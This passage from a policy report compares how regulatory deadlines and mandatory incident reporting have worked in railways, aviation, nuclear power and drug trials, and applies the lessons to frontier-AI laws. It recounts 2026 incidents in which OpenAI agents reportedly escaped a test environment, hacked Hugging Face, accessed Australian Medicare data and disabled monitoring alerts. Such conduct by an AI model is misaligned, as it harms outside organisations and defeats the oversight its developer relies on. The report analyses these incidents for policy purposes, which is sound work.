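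The extra 47 days probably made little difference to the corrosion, which had been growing for years, and the lid held. But the plant ran for those weeks with a dangerous weakness that a December inspection would very likely have exposed. The inspection was meant to find cracks, but it also found the corrosion, which was worse. When a regulator postpones an inspection, it risks delaying the discovery of problems nobody has thought of, as well as the one it is looking for.

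### Deadlines for approving medicines

A 1992 law required the regulator itself, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to decide on 90% of new drug applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). Congress shortened the standard limit to ten months in 1997, with six months for priority drugs. The deadlines were meant to get useful medicines to patients sooner, so a missed deadline also harmed public health.

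*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether the deadlines had made the FDA careless, using the approval times of all new kinds of drug the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline, which had not happened earlier. The paper then compared drugs approved in those two months with the rest, counting later safety problems such as withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry.

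In the original data, 14% of the drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline later had safety problems, against 3% of the others. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings. He said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, and he put his raw data online. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Spotlight*. The rounded percentages imply that the odds of a later safety problem were about 5.3 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline in the original data, and about 3.4 times as high in the corrected data.

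That is a large difference, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The study was also observational, and drugs with difficult applications may be more likely both to be decided close to the deadline and to cause trouble later, even if reviewers didn't hurry. The bunching is the firmer finding, and it shows that the deadline changed when the FDA made its decisions. The evidence that the deadline made those decisions worse is only suggestive.

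Drug companies also face deadlines after what the FDA calls accelerated approval. The agency lets a drug onto the market on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Many of these trials ran late. The drugs stayed on sale in the meantime, so companies had little reason to hurry a trial that might lead to a drug's withdrawal. Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, in the same spending law that gave Boeing its exemption. The FDA can now require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

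### Why some dates held and others moved

The table compares the main deadlines, with the railways' original and final dates on separate rows.

| Deadline | Could the work be done in time? | Who would have borne the cost of enforcement? | Interim steps | Who could allow more time? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railways, 2015 | Not by most railways | Passengers and shippers | Plans and annual reports | Congress | Three to five more years |
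| Railways, 2018 to 2020 | Yes | Passengers and shippers | All hardware and spectrum by the end of 2018 | The regulator, under criteria set by law | Met |
| 737 MAX, 2022 | Yes, with a costly redesign | Boeing, its workers and airlines | None | Congress | Exemption in return for upgrades |
| Car emissions, 1975 | Uncertain | Carmakers, workers and buyers | Interim standards from 1973 | The EPA for one year, then Congress | Five to six years late |
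| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Yes | The plant's owner | None | NRC staff | 47 days late |
| Drug reviews, from 1992 | Usually | The FDA | None | Congress | Approvals bunched just before the deadline |

Whether deadlines held was only loosely related to whether the technology to meet them existed. Boeing could have redesigned its cockpit and FirstEnergy could have shut its reactor, but both got more time. Whether the work was possible is a better guide to whether an extension was reasonable. The railways had a decent excuse in 2015, much stronger than FirstEnergy's.

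The disruption that enforcement would cause explains more. Congress was never going to let commuter trains stop over a missing radio system, and the railways knew it. In the car case, the judges demanded more proof from the EPA because enforcement could have been so disruptive. The drug deadline was different because the agency that was late would have lost funding, and it changed its behaviour. A default consequence works best when it hurts whoever caused the delay and few other people. Before 2015, the rail regulator sought a power closer to this, which would have let it require other safety technology on particular lines until the main system was ready, and trains could have kept running with some extra protection.

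The railways' final deadline is the most encouraging case, but several things had changed at once, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The equipment had matured, and by the end the government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. The hardware milestone also let the regulator spot stragglers months ahead, which the earlier annual reports had not done. In the summer of 2018, the regulator could identify three large commuter railways that might not qualify for the extra two years because each had installed less than 90% of its hardware.

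Who could grant more time, and on what terms, also mattered. Congress moved two deadlines under heavy lobbying, but it did so in public and got hardware milestones from the railways and safety upgrades from Boeing. The NRC staff negotiated with a single company over a date that had no legal force. For the railways' last two years, the regulator had to grant an extension to any company that met the conditions in the law, which left less to bargain over and required the company to have done most of the work.

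### Whether a deadline would hold for frontier developers

Frontier developers will probably meet deadlines for publishing a safety framework, hiring an auditor or reporting incidents, since they can already do all three. A deadline for making a model safe enough is closer to the one in the 1970 emissions law, which required something nobody had yet done. The success of catalytic converters is a reason to try such a deadline, but Congress gave carmakers a numerical limit that engineers could measure at the exhaust pipe, and no such limit exists yet for catastrophic risk from an AI model.

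Enforcement may be less disruptive than it was for the railways, provided that the default consequence applies to new models. If a developer cannot release its next model, its customers can keep using the current one. Switching off a model that hospitals and businesses already rely on would be much more like stopping the trains. The ban on deployment in S. 2938 would therefore be easier to sustain against a model that had not yet gone on sale, though the MAX case shows that it might still not hold. Boeing's two variants had not entered service either, but the company had more than 1,000 orders and a workforce that mattered to Congress. A large AI company could make a similar argument about its investors and customers, and add that foreign rivals were moving ahead.

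The small number of companies could make a deadline easier or harder to enforce. If all of the five or so largest developers were late, the government would be in the position it faced with the railways in 2015. If only one was late, the others would have already paid for the work and would have good reason to oppose an extension for it. Freight railways told GAO they feared that case-by-case extensions would put early finishers at a disadvantage.

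The American proposals largely lack interim milestones. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers up to a year to publish a framework and sets no checkpoints. This hardly matters for a document, but it would matter a great deal for securing model weights, which could take months of engineering. A law could require a plan after three months, an outside test after six, and full compliance after a year, so that a regulator would learn of a problem with half the time left.

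Extensions would have to be much shorter than in the older industries. The railways took five extra years. If the length of task an AI model can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reports, it would double 15 times in that period, and a safeguard designed at the start might be of little use by the end. A regulator that could extend a deadline by a few weeks at a time, under published criteria, would suit the technology better than a legislature that moves the date by years. The regulator would also need to impose temporary protections, such as limits on who can use the model, until the safeguard was ready.

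## What developers must report, to whom and how fast

Frontier developers make four kinds of report, or would under the bills before Congress. They publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They also send officials confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and notices of serious incidents. The laws differ most over incidents. California's SB 53, for example, did not cover the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

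### Frameworks and model reports

A model report describes what the developer did before releasing a particular model, whereas a safety framework sets out its plans. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new or substantially changed model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. California classes a developer as large if its revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers of any size to publish their risk assessments and the results.

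Neither text prescribes particular tests. A developer reports the assessments that its own framework calls for, so a company that promises fewer tests has less to report. But SB 53 also requires large developers to do what their frameworks promise. In September 2026 The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken the law. The group could raise the complaint without an inspection because the missing documents should have been public.

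Developers can redact both kinds of document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under SB 53 they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, would also let developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could then black out most of the description of its safeguards and give the public only its reasons for doing so, but the bill would also require it to send the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

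The bill also has an exception for models supplied under confidentiality terms for security reasons. The developer could send the report on such a model to the Under Secretary and would not have to publish it until releasing the model without those terms.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but they publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

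The penalty for a false statement depends on which report contains it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Only large developers face the law's fines. The FRONTIER Act would ban only inaccuracies in model reports that the developer knows about, and each day of a violation would count separately. The ban would not cover a false incident notice or internal-use summary, so federal prosecutors would have to use the general law that makes it a crime to lie to a government agency. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

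The EU's penalties can be much larger. The Commission can formally request information from a developer and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to disclose who owns them. A privately held developer would have to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more and renew its statement every year. It could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. The fine would be only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

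### Risks from models used internally

Developers publish a model report only when they release a model. They often use their most capable models internally for months before release, and during that time a model can escape their control or help someone steal their secrets. The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires and the FRONTIER Act would require are meant to cover this period.

In California the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff who need to see them. They are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the codified text at Counsel Stack. Secrecy is easier to justify for these summaries than for a framework, since an account of how an unreleased model could evade its developer's controls might help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the account is accurate.

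The emergency office would also struggle to check it. The office receives a summary of the developer's self-assessment, and SB 53 does not entitle it to demand the full assessment. The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator a second source of information on the very large developers. Their independent verification organisations would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to examine internal use as well as released models. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

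### Incident reports compared

The table compares incident-reporting rules. The two federal bills and New York's RAISE Act were not in force during the events of summer 2026.

| Law or bill | What counts as an incident | Time limit | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable public authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
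| RAISE Act | Closely follows SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
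| EU code of practice | As in the AI Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category | From awareness of the model's involvement: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | As in the AI Act | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply |
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception, as in SB 53 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement | $1 million per violation per day |
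| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to others | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day |

Illinois also requires incident reports, as AEI notes. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would also have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, so the department would not depend entirely on developers for warnings.

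California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list almost the same reportable incidents, but SB 53 counts unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control only if they result in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for either event. Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt or killed, and by then the thief might have been running the model for months.

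When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and a lawyer could argue that a company still investigating a suspicion has not yet discovered anything.

Early reports will often be wrong or incomplete, which is the usual objection to short deadlines. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address this by requiring little at first and letting developers amend their reports later. A Californian report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A company could write that in an afternoon. The report does not have to include the cause of the incident or what the company has done to prevent another, so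 officials would have to learn those things in some other way.

Companies also object to reporting the same event to several governments on different schedules. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the emergency office designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with California's. The federal rule need not require reports to California, so the state might lose information it would otherwise receive in exchange for a simpler system. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that loss by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports.

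### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and said that the models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

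SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report that it had lost control of its agents, because nobody was killed or injured. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

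One argument for the opposite view is that SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI described its test as one that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation, which is different from prompting them to deceive OpenAI. If the agents hid what they were doing, the exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to prove the deception and the higher risk, which would be much harder than showing that the agents had broken into another company.

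Later, in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This is a better candidate for a report under this part of SB 53, because it apparently involved ordinary internal use, so the exclusion for tests would not apply. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on what the agents did and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

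The Hugging Face incident would probably not be reportable under New York's RAISE Act either, since its definition is so similar to SB 53's. The Act's shorter deadline would therefore make no difference. The incident would be reportable under the FRONTIER Act, because loss of control counts on its own and the bill's exclusion for tests applies only to deception. OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it. The bill does not define loss of control, but it would be odd to say that a company still controlled agents that had left its test environment and were attacking someone else.

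The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the breach, might not have required OpenAI to report it. The Act's reporting duty does not apply during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing, and it covers only systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could have argued that the breach was exempt on both grounds.

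The government could reasonably have replied that the agents started inside a test but attacked Hugging Face outside it, and that one of the models involved was GPT-5.6. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports both facts. The drafters could settle the matter by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment. Companies would still not have to report every successful red-team exercise, which is presumably why the exclusion exists.

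In Europe, the attack fits the code of practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days, in this case by 25 July. It fits the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident less well, because that definition depends on harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models in July, because its power to do so began in August.

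OpenAI made its public announcement a day after its finding, sooner than any of these deadlines required. A legal duty would therefore not have made the news public faster. It would mainly have given officials a formal report and a reason to ask for more. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped anyone stop the attack either. The attack lasted less than 72 hours, so even if OpenAI had noticed it at the start, it could have reported on time after the attack was over.

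### The Australian Medicare portal

The other event took much longer to come to light. In June 2026 OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

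OpenAI's disclosure on 10 September would have missed the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit whichever day in August the company learned of the access. If it learned on 31 August, a report would have been due by 3 September, making the disclosure a week late. If it learned on 1 August, the report would have been due by 4 August, making the disclosure 37 days late. At $1 million a day, the maximum penalty for the delay would be between $7 million and $37 million. New York's RAISE Act also has a 72-hour limit, which would give roughly the same dates, but it would cover the event only if someone had been injured or the event had met another part of the definition.

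The five-day limit in the EU code would have expired between 6 August and 5 September, making the disclosure five to 35 days late. This assumes that the breach was serious enough to qualify and that European officials had to be told about an intrusion in Australia, neither of which is certain.

Under the 15-day limit in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would have reported on time if it learned of the access on or after 26 August, and up to 25 days late otherwise. But SB 53 would not have applied, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The Kill Switch Act would not have applied either if the access came from structured testing.

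All of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so none would have started between the access in June and OpenAI's discovery in August. A shorter deadline would not have shortened that period, and a company that monitors its models badly has less to report than one that monitors them well. OpenAI has proposed addressing this by amending California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover both of the summer's incidents. OpenAI made the proposal after opposing state AI safety legislation in 2024.

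Outsiders can also find incidents that a developer has missed. AI companies have disclosed other escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let members of the public report incidents. Under both texts, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, probably because many will be worthless. A regulator that ignored the public's reports would lose its best check on what developers fail to notice.

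Both texts also fail to require developers to notify victims as well as officials. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare access to California on time, the state could have passed the report to the federal government, but SB 53 would not have required anyone to tell Australia. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations itself. A duty to notify victims would be easy to add and would help the people best placed to limit the damage.

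### What officials have received so far

Nobody outside government can yet judge how well SB 53's incident reporting works. By early December 2026, no count of the incident reports received by the Office of Emergency Services had appeared. The office's annual reports, which start in 2027, must anonymise and combine the incidents. If the office has received only a few incident reports, it may struggle to say anything useful without revealing which company was involved. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal report from January 2028.

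A low number of reports could mean that serious incidents are rare, that developers are not reporting them, or that the definition excludes most of what goes wrong. The summer's events suggest that the definition is at least part of the explanation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules, and argues that California needs to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. It also raises the question of how officials should sort the reports they get.

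A broader definition of reportable incidents could require developers to report many minor events. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each event met the FRONTIER Act's definition, the company would have owed the government more than 80 reports. Some would have described minor lapses, and at least one would have described a major attack. Lawmakers could ask for a brief periodic list of minor events and keep the 72-hour deadline for events that affect outsiders or involve theft of model weights. The regulator would then have a record of near misses without having to treat each one as an emergency.

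On 18 November, California said it would go further and announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to CNA, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in September, promising to lean towards transparency when it was unsure how much an event mattered. This commitment is wider than what SB 53 requires, but OpenAI can withdraw it.

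The European Commission can request information from developers of general-purpose models as well as rely on incident reports, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce those requests. It must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline for the answer. The Commission could therefore ask a developer about an event like the one in Australia even if the developer believed that it was not a serious incident. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53, so the state had to rely on its attorney general.

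### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in what CNA described as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

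The suit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

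Both claims rest on much older and more general law rather than directly on SB 53, which the Associated Press, CNA and IBTimes UK do not mention in their accounts of the complaint. SB 53 could still play a part, because the ban on unlawful practices allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes. But OpenAI's silence towards the emergency office would not have breached SB 53 if that law did not require the company to report the attack.

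Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. The total could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is asking for court orders too, which would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget, and could matter much more than the fines.

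OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's disclosures lend this some support, since it reported in July that its models had escaped from tests and entered three outside organisations' systems. OpenAI also said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

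The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta's complaint describes its answers to his subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, including blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the attacks (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). Under a broader version of SB 53, the state would have received a report within 15 days of discovery instead of having to send a subpoena two months later. But the law's short form would not have answered those detailed questions either.

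The suit also gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they disclose. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a number he knew because OpenAI had reported it to his office. He would have had less to use against a company that had kept no such count.

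## Whether mandatory reporting makes an industry safer

Supporters expect mandatory reporting to improve safety in three ways: regulators learn about problems they could not have seen themselves, companies learn from one another's failures, and companies that must disclose their failures try harder to avoid them. Aviation, nuclear power and medical research have decades of experience with mandatory reporting. Most of the evidence is about how well people report, and much less shows that reporting prevents harm.

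### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

Aviation requires reports of events that are hard to hide. Aircraft operators must immediately tell the NTSB about accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about listed kinds of failure within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. But often only the crew knows about a near miss, so in 1975 the FAA set up a voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, alongside the mandatory reports.

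The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, keeps no copy of it, and removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. But it passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA may not use any other report in an enforcement case, though it can still act on a violation it hears about from another source.

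In that event the report gives its author limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she learned of it or should have.

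An earlier version of the rule counted the ten days for filing a report from the date of the flight, according to *Time to file a NASA report*, a column from the pilots' association AOPA. A pilot who discovered a mistake two weeks later had already lost the protection.

NASA has received around two million reports since 1976, and the FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality in that time. People will clearly report their own mistakes on these terms. It is harder to say how many accidents this has prevented. American airlines became far safer over the same decades, but they also got better engines, better training, and instruments that warn of high ground and other aircraft. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a hazard is, because a thousand reports about one airport may mean only that its pilots are more interested in getting immunity.

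### Boeing and the "AOA Disagree" alert

Boeing's 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose that measures the angle of attack (AOA), the angle at which the wing meets the air. An alert called "AOA Disagree" was supposed to tell pilots when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Every MAX was meant to have it, but the software enabled it only on planes with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert.

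According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing identified the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and decided the following month to fix it in 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it produced a manual for the Indonesian airline Lion Air that described the alert as working. Boeing disclosed the fault only after a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, about 14 months after finding it.

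The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. One of them had agreed to the delay but had not passed the information on to the FAA. The committee wanted the FAA to give such employees a direct channel for their concerns and encourage them to use it.

The evidence does not show that a prompt report would have prevented the Lion Air crash. There were three missed chances to discover the aircraft's faulty sensor, and a working alert would have been one of them. Telling the FAA that the alert did not work would not in itself have repaired it, and neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. Three members of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later described the affair as a failure of accountability, not of safety, in the committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*. As of November 2021, they knew of no action the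 FAA had taken against Boeing over it.

The omission of a simulator result probably mattered more. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both MAX crashes, activated unexpectedly, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four. Boeing had no duty to share that result, and the committee thought it should have had one, according to Business Jet Traveler. A duty to report only failures in service would not have covered the simulator test. The reports that accompany new AI models are the nearest equivalent to sharing such results, but they cover only the tests that the developer's own plan calls for.

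### Event reports in nuclear power

Nuclear operators have much less freedom to decide what to report. Under rules the NRC adopted in 2000, an operator must notify the agency within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours after events such as an emergency shutdown of a running reactor, and eight after finding, for example, serious damage to a barrier that contains radioactive material. The shortest limit applies where officials may have to protect people nearby. For most significant events, the operator must also submit a written report within 60 days explaining the cause, the safety consequences, any similar earlier events and what it is doing to prevent another.

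The NRC publishes most of these notices and reports so engineers at other plants can check for the same weakness, but publication does not guarantee that they will. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. The NRC knew about the event, and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but they received no clear warning. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

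After that accident the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which analyses events from every American plant and checks whether its members act on the lessons. The NRC also sends warnings. In 2001, after the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks, the NRC requested nozzle inspections. The resulting inspection at Davis-Besse, a plant run by a different operator, came late but exposed a much worse problem, a hole in the reactor lid.

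The same case shows how a company can defeat a reporting system. In 2006 Davis-Besse's operating company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million.

A typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in about 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. But the NRC also has inspectors stationed at every plant, and the industry overhauled its training and maintenance after Three Mile Island, so nobody can isolate how much of the improvement came from reporting.

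### Missing results from clinical trials

The best measurements come from medical research, because anyone can look up which reports are missing. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the trial's main completion date. Without such a duty, a company can publish only its successes, giving doctors too favourable a picture of a treatment.

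The first trials under the law's detailed rules had to report in January 2018. For *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole register every month from March 2018 to September 2019. They excluded trials that the law did not cover, were not yet due, or had certificates allowing a delay. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported within the year and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

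The odds of reporting a trial on time were about 12 times as high for large sponsors, which ran many trials, as for small ones. They were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers who advise sponsors, many sponsors do not know about the duty or forget the date. The handful of frontier developers with legal departments should find the deadline easier to remember, but this does not help when a developer has something to hide.

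DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement, and the record supports them. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, so a report a year late could bring a fine of $3.65 million. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice inviting the sponsor to comply, and may follow it with a formal one. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* counts 58 preliminary notices from 2013 to April 2021, and *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) puts the total at 232 by April 2026. The two counts imply that the pace rose from about seven a year to about 35. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* listed eight formal notices and no fines. The FDA has refused a petition to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

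The FDA argues in its defence that notices work without fines. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), written from inside the agency, calls notices very effective for the trials that receive them. It adds that fewer than 15% of the studies registered between 2017 and 2023 appear to fall under the law, and that the FDA must gather evidence that the law covers a trial before acting. Both points are fair, but notices can't work on sponsors that don't receive them.

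In the newest official count, FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the site, compared with 36.2% in DeVito's count. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the FDA did not disclose what period it examined, so the two figures may not be comparable. The FDA also did not say how many sponsors reported on time. In March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

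Public disclosure has therefore disciplined sponsors only moderately. Anyone can see which results are missing, and three in ten still are.

### Punishment and candour

People report less when a report can cost them more. Suppose a developer discovers a serious incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it would cost $20 million in total, of which $12 million is a fine for the safety failure and $8 million is repairs and lost business. If the developer hides the incident and the regulator finds out, the developer pays the same $20 million plus a $10 million fine for concealment. At a 10% chance of detection, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $3 million (10% of $30 million), so a company that cared only about money would hide it.

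The table shows, in millions of dollars, how this changes if the law waives the $12 million fine for honest reporters, raises the fine for concealment to $100 million, or does both.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment, 10% chance of detection | Expected cost of concealment, 40% chance | Reporting is cheaper if the chance is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position | 20 | 3 | 12 | 67% |
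| Immunity for reporters | 8 | 3 | 12 | 27% |
| Heavier fine for concealment | 20 | 12 | 48 | 17% |
| Immunity and heavier fine | 8 | 12 | 48 | 7% |

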